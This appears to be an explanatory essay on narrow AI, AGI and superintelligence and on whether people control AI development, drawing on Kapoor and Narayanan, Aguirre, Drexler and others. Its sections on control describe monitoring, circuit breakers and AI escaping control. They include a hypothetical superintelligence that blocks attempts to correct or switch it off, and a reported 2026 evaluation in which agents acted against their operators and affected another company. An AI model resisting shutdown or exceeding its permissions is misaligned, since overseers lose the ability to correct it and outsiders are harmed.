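# Narrow AI, General AI and Superintelligence: Do People Still Control the Direction of AI Development?

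## What narrow, general and superintelligent AI mean, and what there is to control

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work which used to require human thought. Some can only play chess, while others write essays, software and business letters on request. Some companies are openly trying to build machines that would match or outdo people at every kind of intellectual work.

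Many writers find these differences reassuring and conclude that people still decide where the technology goes. Some point out that today's systems are only tools. Others argue that people can keep building tools without ever building anything that surpasses humans. Testing this conclusion requires care with the terms "general AI" and "control", because each has several meanings that are easy to confuse.

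### Four kinds of AI

Narrow AI is AI built for one task or a family of related tasks. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, but it cannot play chess or translate a letter. Narrow systems can still be very good at their tasks. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, played chess better than almost anyone alive.

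General-purpose AI can do many kinds of task, including some that nobody specifically trained it for. The best-known example is ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. It runs on a large language model, a program that learns statistical patterns from enormous amounts of text and produces new text word by word. The boundary between narrow and general-purpose AI is disputed. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (Rehak, 2025) classes language models as narrow AI, along with chess computers.

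Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all human intellectual work at expert level or above. Other definitions set different standards. *Artificial general intelligence*, a reference page from the engineers' professional association IEEE, requires competence to carry over from one field to another without fresh training for each task. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, worked with the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and others on a scale that compares AI with a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced, scored 57% on it in 2025. Rehak's description of AGI is far more demanding and includes consciousness and emotions. People who disagree about whether AGI exists may therefore still agree about what existing machines can do.

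Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses people, including groups of experts, at essentially all intellectual tasks. No such system exists. Including groups in the definition matters because governments and companies mostly steer technology, and a machine that could outthink any single person might still be unable to outthink them.

### Where the terms came from

The idea of superintelligence is older than the term AGI. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician Good (1965) imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man". He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and later writers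 call it recursive self-improvement.

The passage, which Gizmodo reprints, ends with Good's claim that the first such machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good opened the paper by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early, but was much less sure that people could control it afterwards.

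The terms "weak AI" and "strong AI" come from philosophy and concern minds. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) defined weak AI as the view that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, and strong AI as the view that a computer with the right program "really is a mind" and literally understands things. He attacked strong AI with a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with English rules for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions, and the man's answers look exactly like a native speaker's, yet he understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

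Searle's distinction between weak and strong AI doesn't depend on how many tasks a machine can do. By his reasoning, the Chinese room would be no closer to having a mind if it could answer questions on every subject better than any expert. Rehak observes that people still regularly use "weak" to mean narrow and "strong" to mean general. This confusion is harmful in arguments about control. A machine can take actions that its operators fail to stop without understanding anything in Searle's sense, but confusing the terms can encourage people to think that a machine without a mind can't escape control.

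That confusion is partly why "AGI" caught on. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on machines with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, and needed a title. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that the editors disliked "strong AI" because Searle had already given it a meaning, and because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed insulting to the makers of a program like Deep Blue. The inventor Ray Kurzweil avoided the insult by pairing "strong" with "narrow".

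Goertzel learned some years later that a Maryland researcher, Mark Gubrud, had used the phrase before Legg. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud (1997) applied it to systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can take a person's place in essentially any industrial or military operation. Gubrud added that such systems need not be conscious, as long as they can do the work.

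In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Bostrom (1998) also left open whether a superintelligence would be conscious. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills. This definition excludes companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and in many fields they perform worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can hold a conversation with the scientific community.

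### Autonomy and generality

Autonomy is how far a system acts without human input or approval, and generality is how wide a range of tasks it can handle. Either can be high while the other is low. A thermostat runs a heating system all winter without human input, but does nothing else. A chatbot that only answers questions can cover almost any subject, but the user has to take any action. Developers can combine the two properties by using a general-purpose model to build an agent, an AI system that takes actions in pursuit of a goal with little or no approval of each step. The physicist Anthony Aguirre reserves the name AGI for machines that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence.

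The term "tool" describes how autonomous an AI system is, not how general. Tool AI helps people do things while they keep the important decisions. A general-purpose chatbot can fit that description, and a narrow system may not. Rehak mentions the high-frequency trading crashes of 2012, and trading programs are very narrow. Rehak attributes such events to complex randomness or error, not to any intention on the software's part. That is surely right, but people can lose money either way.

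Rehak also points out that engineers use "autonomous" in a modest sense. In factories and transport, it means that people still set the goals and rules, while the system has some flexibility in working out the steps. This is a fair account, but the amount of flexibility can vary widely. Someone who gives a system a goal and a free choice of means has kept less control than someone who approves each step.

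Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes three meanings of "general": a system can handle data it wasn't trained on, engineers can train one type of algorithm for many different tasks, or a machine can learn as flexibly as people do. A protein program can handle unfamiliar proteins and use the same type of algorithm as a chatbot but still be narrow. Only the third meaning comes close to AGI.

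### What control consists of

Most writing on "loss of control" is about people failing to restrain an AI system, and it seldom defines control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) starts from what people want to achieve. In its definition, a person is in control if they can choose plausibly attainable goals and reliably reach them, and the result was not inevitable. A lottery player who hopes to win is not in control, because nobody can reliably win a fair lottery. Nobody controls the sunrise either, because it will happen whatever people do.

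Chin and colleagues use "entity" for whoever sets the goals, which may be a person, a company, a government or a loose community, and "system" for the means of reaching them. They then list four aspects of control:

- **Setting and re-setting goals.** The entity has to be able to choose goals, and to drop or replace them when they fail or stop being worth pursuing.
- **A control loop.** The system senses its surroundings, decides and intervenes, over and over. A thermostat reads the temperature, compares it with the setting, switches the heating on or off, and reads the temperature again.
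- **Requisite variety.** The system needs enough capacity to deal with whatever its surroundings throw at it. A heater too weak for a blizzard fails this test, and so does a strong one whose thermostat takes one reading a year. Unused capacity does not help: if someone has capped a powerful heater at half strength, the room may still be cold.
- **Goal alignment.** The goals of the parts have to serve the goals of the whole wherever the two meet. A delivery company needs drivers who mean to arrive on time. It has no stake in whether a driver spends the evenings learning the guitar.

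A delivery company sets routes, rules and bonuses and leaves the driving to its drivers. Some social theorists deny that this kind of influence is control, and hold that outsiders can only disturb a political system or a public debate, never command it. Chin and colleagues reply that an entity is in control, if imperfectly, when it shapes conditions so that the results it wants reliably follow. Their view is more useful for AI policy, because a government would work mainly through laws, money and permits and would hardly ever direct a laboratory's daily research.

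Chin and colleagues also state their definition as a function. Let f(g, s) be "yes" when g is a plausible goal and s is a system that can reliably achieve it. An entity is in control of goal g if it has some s available for which f(g, s) = yes. An entity that controls g may not control another goal h, even if h is a sub-goal of g, because it may have no suitable system for h. The question "Do people control AI?" therefore needs to specify which people and which goal. Chin and colleagues are willing to call Google DeepMind in control because it has AGI as a long-term goal and is making progress. That is not evidence that the public controls whether AGI arrives.

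Chin and colleagues leave the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" in their definition to the context, so two people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether anyone is in control.

### Controlling a system and controlling development

Control of a system is people's ability to direct, correct and stop a particular AI system. Control of development is people's ability to decide whether anyone builds a given kind of AI and, if so, how fast. All four aspects apply to both kinds of control, but what each aspect requires differs between them.

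| Aspect | Control of a system | Control of development |
|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | The operator chooses the task and can change it midway | Some body of people decides which kinds of AI to allow and can reverse the decision |
| Control loop | The operator sees what the system is doing and can step in | That body knows what developers are building and can step in |
| Requisite variety | The operator can respond to anything the system may do, in time | The rules can deal with every developer, including secret and foreign ones |
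| Goal alignment | The system's sub-goals serve the operator's purpose | Developers' goals fit the decision |

People can have full control of every AI system and still lack control of AI development. Gubrud's 1997 paper contains such a scenario. Gubrud expected AI to make possible a fully automated war machine that leaders could send into action "without delay or resistance". Yet the states in the scenario need not want the arms race that produces it. Each one builds because a rival might, and because falling behind could mean defeat. Gubrud's precedent is the nuclear arms race. People had foreseen the danger, but distrust, arrogance and rapid technical progress kept the race going until thousands of missiles stood minutes from their targets. The AI part was speculation, and the nuclear history is mixed, since Gubrud also credits people with placing restraints on the offensive race. Still,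 one coherent scenario is enough to show that people can have machines that obey them without having chosen the direction of development.

Now suppose the opposite case, in which one country leads the world in AI and has no rival to fear. Its citizens argue for ten years, hold a vote that could go either way, and commission a superintelligence. The machine then blocks every attempt to correct it or switch it off. The citizens had full control over development but have none over the system it produced. Good meant his condition about docility to exclude this outcome. They would probably lose control of development too, because a machine that nobody can stop could design its own successors.

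People control AI development only if they can make it turn out differently. If competition would have produced general AI whatever any one company did, a company that builds it deliberately reaches its goal without controlling whether general AI comes.

### The two arguments

One argument starts from AI as it is now. Rehak comes close to it in describing AI as a "human-directed tool" that serves the purposes of the organisations behind it. With every step written out, the argument runs as follows:

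1. Every AI system in use today is narrow.
2. A narrow AI system is a tool: people set its goals and can correct or stop it.
3. So people control the AI systems in use today.
4. Whoever controls the systems in use also controls which systems come next.
5. So people control the direction of AI development.

Premise 4 carries the argument from control of a system to control of development, and it is the easiest one to leave unspoken.

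The other argument can hold even if a superintelligence might escape control, because it depends on the option of never building one. "People" here has to mean a group that can bind every capable developer, because if only one company holds back, its competitors can still build one.

1. Tool AI and superintelligence differ enough that developers can build the one without building the other.
2. Tool AI can supply most of what people want from AI, so they have good reason to stop there.
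3. People are able to choose tool AI and to make every developer who could build superintelligence keep to that choice.
4. So whether anyone builds superintelligence depends on what people choose.
5. So people control the direction of AI development.

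## The argument that AI is still a tool directed by people

A tool can have many uses and still be directed by people, as electricity is. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, uses electricity and the internet as models for AI. It is probably the most careful case for seeing AI as a tool under human direction, and it does not depend on the shaky premise that every AI system in use today is narrow.

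Kapoor and Narayanan call AI "normal" as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and a prescription for how to treat it. They see AI as a tool that people "can and should remain in control of", and think this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. The description, prediction and prescription each need their own support. The prediction could fail even if the description is true today, and people often don't follow even good prescriptions.

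### Against the picture of a separate species

Utopian and dystopian writers both tend to treat AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. They often rank species and future machines on a single scale of intelligence. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that nobody has defined intelligence well enough to compare it across species, let alone measure it on one scale.

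Kapoor and Narayanan also think this picture of intelligence leaves out tools. People today differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because of better knowledge and technology. In that sense, modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore compare AI with people using AI, and see no useful sense in which AI alone is more intelligent.

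They admit that chess is a difficult case for their argument. A person working with a chess program can hardly do better than play the moves it suggests. They expect few other tasks to be like chess, because few depend so heavily on fast calculation. For instance, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections or persuading others to act against their own interests.

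### Capability, power and slow adoption

Kapoor and Narayanan define capability as what a system can do and power as its ability to change its surroundings. They expect AI's capabilities to keep growing indefinitely. The fear is that greater capability will give AI systems more power, and that people will then lose control. People could intervene at either step. Researchers who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep a very capable system from gaining power, so they work on alignment, which means making the system act in line with human interests. Kapoor and Narayanan have little faith in alignment and would rather keep capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power.

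An AI model that devises brilliant trading strategies has no effect on the market until someone gives it an account and some money. Narayanan said on the podcast Hard Fork that a system's power depends partly on the environment in which people deploy it, and "that environment is something that we control" (quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?*, 2025). A single firm clearly controls how much money it gives its model, but it is less clear who "we" are when thousands of firms decide separately and each worries about falling behind the others.

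Kapoor and Narayanan expect people to hand over power to AI slowly. They distinguish three stages, each with its own limits on speed: the invention of new methods, such as large language models; the development of products; and adoption, when people and organisations start using those products.

Their evidence on high-stakes uses comes partly from their own earlier work. They compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting what they will do or what will happen to them, such as whether someone will commit a crime. Most of these relied on decades-old statistical techniques. There are good reasons for this caution. The health software company Epic's sepsis prediction tool looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results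 partly reflected diagnoses doctors had already made.

In less dangerous work, habits and organisations determine how quickly people adopt new technology. Electric power took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station to show up in productivity statistics, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines. One study found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

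Practice in the real world is slow too. DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice, but that took more than two decades because developers could not safely let experimental cars learn by crashing.

All this is good evidence about the economy but weaker evidence about control, because people may not use the time that slow adoption gives them. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves give the example of social media companies, which came to rely more on recommendation algorithms because of competition from TikTok. Many people blame these algorithms for social harm, but researchers still disagree about how much they cause, and regulators were slow to act.

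### Where people exercise control

Discussions of AI control tend to focus on two methods that Kapoor and Narayanan regard as opposite extremes. One is alignment, which leaves safety decisions to the AI while it operates. The other requires a person to approve every action. Requiring approval removes most of the benefit of automation, so either the person ends up approving everything without checking or a less careful competitor wins.

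They put more trust in methods between the two, many of which engineers already use for other machines and software:

- **Auditing and monitoring.** Auditors test a system before release and at intervals afterwards. Operators watch it as it runs and step in when its behaviour departs from what they expected.
- **Circuit breakers and fail-safes.** Operations stop automatically when the system crosses a set safety threshold, or the system drops into a safe state when something goes wrong.
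- **Least privilege.** The system has access only to the data and tools that its task requires.
- **Reversible actions.** Designers make sure that people can undo what the system does.
- **Escalation and oversight by simpler AI.** The system passes risky or uncertain decisions to a person, or a simpler and more reliable AI system checks its work.

Kapoor and Narayanan expect a growing share of human work to consist of supervising AI, just as factory work shifted from manual labour towards running machines. They think businesses will mostly insist on this supervision without being forced to, because poorly controlled AI makes too many costly mistakes. In self-driving cars, for example, the cautious Waymo leads, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

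The list describes what Chin and colleagues call a control loop. But control also depends on requisite variety, which means having enough capacity to respond to whatever the system does. A circuit breaker works only if its designers chose the right threshold, and monitoring works only if the monitor can recognise trouble in time. Kapoor and Narayanan are counting on safeguards to keep up. They regard even deception by AI systems as a "mere engineering problem", though an important one, and they point out that developers can use AI to detect it and can examine a model's internal workings.

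The essay's idea of a tool is also very broad. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that in Narayanan's picture of the future, AI takes over most of the decisions made by an executive like Apple's Tim Cook. Such a company could still have auditors, circuit breakers and an off switch, but its AI would no longer be a tool if a tool is something that helps people while they keep the important decisions.

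### The view since 2025

In September 2025 Kapoor and Narayanan published a guide to the essay in their newsletter, which is also called AI as Normal Technology. It argues that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, so there are many chances to shape the results, and the speed of technical progress matters less than people think. They wrote that keeping control of AI without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

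They added that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view, because they predict slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly. This is consistent, but it means news about what AI can do hardly tests their view. They accept that some events would count against it. They are building agent tests to give early warning of AI that could transform whole fields, and they acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens.

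Kapoor and Narayanan's work in 2026 has been largely about agents. A paper they co-wrote, as described by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), suggests that developers should measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. In May 2026 they and three colleagues examined Google's announcement that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. They criticised the announcement because the "single prompt" ran to many thousands of lines, and Google had not said what would count as human help or released the code or logs. But they also wrote that the experiment adds to mounting evidence that agents can do certain kinds of task with little or no human help "for very long periods of time", without getting stuck or confused.

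In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson challenged Kapoor and Narayanan on whether AI is normal at all. He accepts that its effects on jobs have been slow, but thinks that its abilities emerge in ways that even developers do not foresee, and that this could justify extraordinary government controls. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They prefer to make society more resilient, for example by helping hospitals and power grids find and fix weaknesses in their software. They also conceded that attackers can do damage with AI without waiting for any company or public body to adopt it. Slow adoption therefore protects people much better against careless businesses than against criminals.

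*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 critique on the forum LessWrong, also accepts many of their points about benchmarks, reliability and slow adoption, but argues that a technology can spread gradually and still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did.

### Newport, Hoover and an older version

Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026) that nobody knows how to create superintelligence or whether it is possible. He was responding to Anthropic employees who had said the day before that the kinds of AI they were building could kill billions of people within years. He thinks larger language models won't be nearly enough to reach superintelligence, and he calls the hope that models will improve themselves the rest of the way a "rhetorical crutch".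 He adds that many of the most impressive AI systems, including those that predict protein structures and drive cars, have very little to do with language models.

Newport is right that no laboratory has published a method for building superintelligence. His claim that "many, many key technical innovations" are still needed is harder to assess because he doesn't name any of them. The lack of a known method is also a weak reason to be confident that people are in control, since researchers who don't know what it would take to build superintelligence can't be sure which experiments would bring it closer.

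An essay from the Hoover Institution reaches a similar conclusion with little discussion of the technology. It criticizes public debate for setting machines against humans, with some prophets welcoming the machines and others warning that they will replace everyone. The essay argues that AI's fate will depend on the uses that humans design: "We are still driving the story." This is a fair reminder that people are responsible for AI, but designing uses for a technology is different from deciding whether a more powerful version should exist.

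People were already making the tool argument in 2023, when its factual basis was stronger. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, O'Shaughnessy (2023) argued that humans still played the central role in supposed AI discoveries, and that the scientists who had recast old problems into forms AI could handle deserved the credit. He concluded that AI's effects were "ultimately orchestrated by humans". He also observed that huge investments in self-driving vehicles had yet to pay off. Three years later, Newport cited cars that drive themselves through crowded cities as an example of successful AI.

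### The factual premises in late 2026

General-purpose models can now prove major theorems. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, October 2026). The three it withdrew the next day shared a sign error. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt.

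O'Shaughnessy's scientists had to find a clever way to present each problem to the machine. OpenAI's staff still chose the problems but left most of the method to the model. In such work, people still set the goal, which is the first aspect of control, but they have given up much of their say over the steps. Google's operating system experiment follows the same pattern, even accounting for its long prompt.

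This rules out the simplest version of the tool argument, in which people direct AI because it can do only one kind of thing. It also weakens any version in which people stay in control because an agent soon gets confused and has to ask for help. But it doesn't make the models superintelligent, and it doesn't refute Kapoor and Narayanan, who expected capabilities to grow.

### The 2026 evaluation incident

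METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that OpenAI agents in an evaluation had acted against their operators' wishes and affected another company, Hugging Face.

Sceptics reasonably reply that such failures are ordinary engineering and security problems. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford about the social and economic impact of AI, made this argument in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (2026), the day after the story broke. He pointed out that OpenAI had switched off safeguards for the test, and that the system did not set out to pursue aims of its own. It finished the task people had given it and reported the results. Kaplan sees a system's departure from its users' intentions as a bug, for which people are responsible.

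Newport blames OpenAI even more directly. He says that millions of software developers use similar agents every day with few problems, and that the company made a common technology dangerous by adding risky features and removing restrictions. He compares this to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one will avoid crashing long enough to win a contest.

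This reply is a good answer to the idea that the machines woke up and rebelled. It also suggests the kind of safeguards that Kapoor and Narayanan recommend, such as stronger isolation and fewer permissions. But such a bug is still a loss of control over a system, since the operators wanted one thing and got another. Kaplan's definition would count every failure as a bug, however harmful or hard to stop, so it can't show that future failures will be small. An agent with no aims of its own can also cause trouble by pursuing its assigned task in ways that nobody wanted.

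The incident is harder to reconcile with Kapoor and Narayanan's account than with Newport's. They argue that a badly behaved system fails in less critical settings long before anyone trusts it with something important, and that the risks arise at deployment, but this trouble arose during testing. They could answer that OpenAI had in effect deployed the agents by giving them enough access to affect outsiders. That seems reasonable, but it means that laboratories need the same safeguards during development that hospitals and banks need afterwards, and that the speed and care of development matter more than their guide suggests.

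### From present systems to the direction of development

If no existing system is superintelligent, no machine can yet outthink everyone who might want to stop it, so people still have time to build safeguards and pass laws. But this does not mean that existing systems are narrow, or that people can always control them. Early internet worms, programs that copied themselves from computer to computer, were far narrower than any chatbot, yet Kapoor and Narayanan note that such worms did billions of dollars of damage.

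Even complete control of every existing system would not show that people control which systems come next. The strongest sources for the tool argument offer little support on this point. Kapoor and Narayanan place human control mainly at deployment, where people decide what to do with AI that already exists, and they approve of regulators who concentrate on its use. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they doubt that governments could keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. They argue that the core techniques are well known, that rival states can catch up with the leaders within months, and that AI has no physical bottleneck like the enriched uranium needed for nuclear weapons. If they are right, people could control every AI system they use and still be unable to stop others from building dangerous ones.

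They also leave military AI out of their analysis because so much of it is secret and its dynamics are unusual. This limit is sensible for one essay, but it excludes the setting of Gubrud's 1997 scenario, in which states control their weapons and are still caught in an arms race that none of them wants.

Newport's essay supports the conclusion even less. He thinks the leading laboratories are so committed to superintelligence that they seem incapable of reforming themselves, and he calls for outside intervention. He presumably believes people could change the direction of AI development, but he would have no reason to call for intervention if he thought the public was already in charge.

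Kapoor and Narayanan reject technological determinism, as do critics who regard talk of inevitability as rhetoric. But even when an outcome isn't inevitable, there may be no one who can choose it. Automated trading probably contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in American share prices. Each firm could switch off its own programs, but a crash could happen without any firm wanting one. Regulators responded with new circuit breakers, which could apply to every trader because the trades went through markets that the regulators already supervised. No regulator has comparable authority over all the companies and governments that develop AI.

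## The proposal to build tools and stop short of superintelligence

Most supporters of tool AI doubt that anybody steers AI development today but think that people could start. They fear that a superintelligence would escape control, so they want people to decide what to build before one exists.

### Karnofsky's tools and Drexler's services

Holden Karnofsky made the best-known early version of this proposal in 2012. He was helping to run GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and was assessing the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that studied the dangers of superintelligence. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* criticized the institute for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps. It plans routes far better than a person can, but it only displays them, and the driver decides whether to follow one.

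Karnofsky distinguished tools from agents by their procedure. When a user wants to maximize some quantity, both first use their data to work out which action would do so. An agent then takes that action, whereas a tool explains the calculation to the user, including the action's likely effects and other actions that would do well. The calculation can be equally powerful in both cases, so a tool in Karnofsky's sense could be superintelligent.

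Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, replied that the comparison with Google Maps doesn't hold for harder problems. A driver can see roughly whether a suggested route makes sense, but people may have no such check on a plan from a system much cleverer than they are. This is a serious difficulty, because someone who follows a plan they can't judge has kept only a formal right to decide.

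Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed a different model in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He imagined advanced AI as a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task with limited resources and time, as a translation service translates a document and then stops. Some services would design and test others, so AI research itself could become largely automatic. The collection could eventually do almost anything people wanted without containing a single machine that had long-term goals of its own. Good's intelligence explosion would then take place across an industry, with people choosing the tasks.

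Drexler's report is partly a forecast. He thought that ordinary engineering already led towards services and that one all-purpose agent would add little, though he didn't deny that someone could build one. Developers have since departed from his account in one respect, by building single general-purpose models that can translate, write code and answer medical questions without being assembled from specialised parts. A company can still sell such a model as a bounded service that answers one request and stops.

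### Aguirre's three properties

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, turned the idea into a political programme. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that governments should close the "gates" to AGI and superintelligence, and that developers should build powerful tools instead.

Aguirre describes AI systems by their autonomy, generality and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Full AGI has all three at or above the level of the best human experts. He points out that no human meets this standard, which is closer to what a large group of leading experts could do together. Superintelligence goes further. His proposed gates would therefore apply at an earlier stage of AI development than a ban on superintelligence alone.

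Aguirre worries about the combination for two main reasons. First, it makes humans very effective, so a machine that had it could replace people outright instead of helping them. Second, people would be unable to understand or predict such a machine. He thinks a narrow system is predictable in an important way. A chess program may play unexpected moves, but it will only play chess. A general-purpose system may surprise its makers even in the kinds of thing it can do.

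*Engineering the future*, the essay's chapter on what to build instead, gives examples of systems with only one of the properties. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat leading players at the board game Go, is very capable. Aguirre regards these as the least troublesome kind. Systems with two of the properties are more useful but riskier, and he thinks managing them will take major effort. He claims only that tools aren't inherently unsafe, not that they are safe, and likens them to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger.

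Aguirre's tool AI is thus AI that lacks at least one of the three properties and that people can control to a degree that matches its power. The second condition matters because lacking a property doesn't guarantee that people keep the important decisions. For example, a very narrow AI weapon could still decide whom to kill.

### Two requirements for human control

Aguirre wants tools to be under "meaningful human control" and sets two requirements for it. First, people must stay closely involved in what the system does and make the key decisions themselves. Second, the system's makers must guarantee limits on whatever it does on its own. Aguirre defines a guarantee as a probability for some event, together with a reason to believe that number. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already calculate and publish such figures, for instance the average time between failures.

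A mathematical proof would be the best reason to believe a number. Engineers can write a program with a certain property, such as letting a person shut it down, and then prove that it has that property. Aguirre wrote in 2025 that this was possible for fairly short programs and simple properties. He hoped that AI would help people prove things about the software around an AI model, and eventually about the model itself. But a proof covers only the property that someone has written down, so a proof that a system stops when an operator presses the button does not show whether the system could talk the operator out of pressing it.

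He also suggests combining AI models with ordinary software in larger systems whose workings people can follow. No part would come close to AGI, although the whole could be both very general and very capable. This resembles Drexler's collection of services. It also relies heavily on limiting the system's autonomy, because if the whole is general and highly intelligent, only that limit separates it from AGI.

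### Four systems

Applying Aguirre's definitions to four familiar kinds of system gives the following results.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Who takes the key decisions? | Can its makers guarantee limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car | High | Low | High, at driving only | The passenger picks the destination, and the car decides everything on the road | To a large extent, from crash records |
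| AlphaFold | Low | Low | Better than any expert, at one task | Biologists | There is little to limit, since it takes no action |
| Language model that only answers questions | Low | High | Expert level in many subjects | The user, if the user judges the answers | Its makers can limit its actions more easily than its errors |
| 2026 coding agent | High | High, though its makers sell it for one kind of work | Expert level at much of programming | People set the goal and may review the result | Only with difficulty, because it can do so many things |

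AlphaFold is the easiest case. It predicts protein structures better than any human expert, but a wrong prediction does no harm until a biologist relies on it.

A driverless car is a more interesting case because it makes decisions that can kill people. Nobody could approve each use of the brakes, so the car meets the first requirement only if choosing the destination counts as the key decision. It does better on the second requirement because the kinds of road and accident it will meet are known, so after enough miles engineers can estimate how often such cars crash and justify the estimate.

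A language model that only answers questions has two of the three properties, and such models have become much more intelligent since Aguirre wrote. It is a tool in Karnofsky's sense, but it is easy to convert into an agent. Aguirre noted that developers could do this by adding software around the model. He gave a 90% chance that combining models with known techniques would bring AI's ability to act towards goals up to the human level, and a 5% chance that developers would need to invent new techniques.

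Aguirre's 2025 list of tools included "advanced coding assistants", which then mostly helped a programmer who stayed at the keyboard. By 2026, developers had turned these assistants into coding agents that could work for long periods from one long prompt, as in Google's operating system experiment.

A coding agent usually runs on a general-purpose model, and writing software is a much broader job than predicting the shapes of proteins. A system that can write and run its own programs can do much of what a person can do with a computer, including training other AI models. The maker of a coding agent could argue that it is narrow because it has only one job, but the OpenAI agents that affected Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026 also had a limited assignment.

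Autonomy is no easier to define. The same software can be an assistant when a programmer approves every change and an agent when the programmer gives it a goal and leaves it to work alone, so nobody can classify it without knowing how people use it. Even a conscientious programmer who reviews the finished work may be unable to read hundreds of thousands of lines of code. A guarantee is also difficult because, while car makers know they should count crashes, it is much less clear what the maker of a coding agent should count.

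Such an agent probably still falls short of full AGI. It fits better in the category Aguirre calls "expert-competitive", where a system does most tasks at expert level and has significant but limited autonomy, so it is close to the gates but not through them. Aguirre sensibly says that people must take "enormous care" with systems in this position, but a regulator would need more exact guidance.

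### Why AI systems were tools in the first place

According to Aguirre, the general AI systems of early 2025 were mostly tools, partly by design but largely because they weren't competent enough for anyone to trust them with complicated actions. Mistakes add up over a long task. If a system gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and it can't correct its errors, then it gets all n steps right with probability pⁿ. At 97% reliability per step, a 20-step task succeeds only about half the time (0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54).

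By the same formula, a system that is 99.7% reliable per step succeeds about as often on a task of 200 steps. A modest gain in reliability can therefore make it practical to give a system tasks ten times as long. Developers had to keep people involved while systems were unreliable, but as systems improve, people stay involved only if someone decides they should. So the fact that most AI systems used to be tools is poor evidence that people chose tools.

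### What tools could provide

Aguirre thinks people would give up "surprisingly little" by doing without AGI, although it is disputed whether tools can match general systems. He argues that the world already has physicists and doctors, and that AI can make them more productive without replacing them. He concedes that cures for diseases would take longer and considers this a real loss. But he favours waiting until people can build AGI safely, because they can still enjoy its benefits later, whereas a disaster might be permanent. The argument is weaker for people who are seriously ill now, because they may not live to see those benefits.

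Aguirre is less confident that people can manage the tools themselves. Criminals could use them to design chemical weapons, companies could use them to make products more addictive, and many workers could lose their jobs. His answer to whether society can cope with such risks is "a clear...maybe". He is more hopeful about tools comparable to the most advanced systems of early 2025, which he thinks are probably manageable given will and coordination. Developers have since gone well beyond those systems, so his view doesn't automatically cover the most capable tools of 2026, even if all of them stay outside the gates.

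### The Statement and the Declaration

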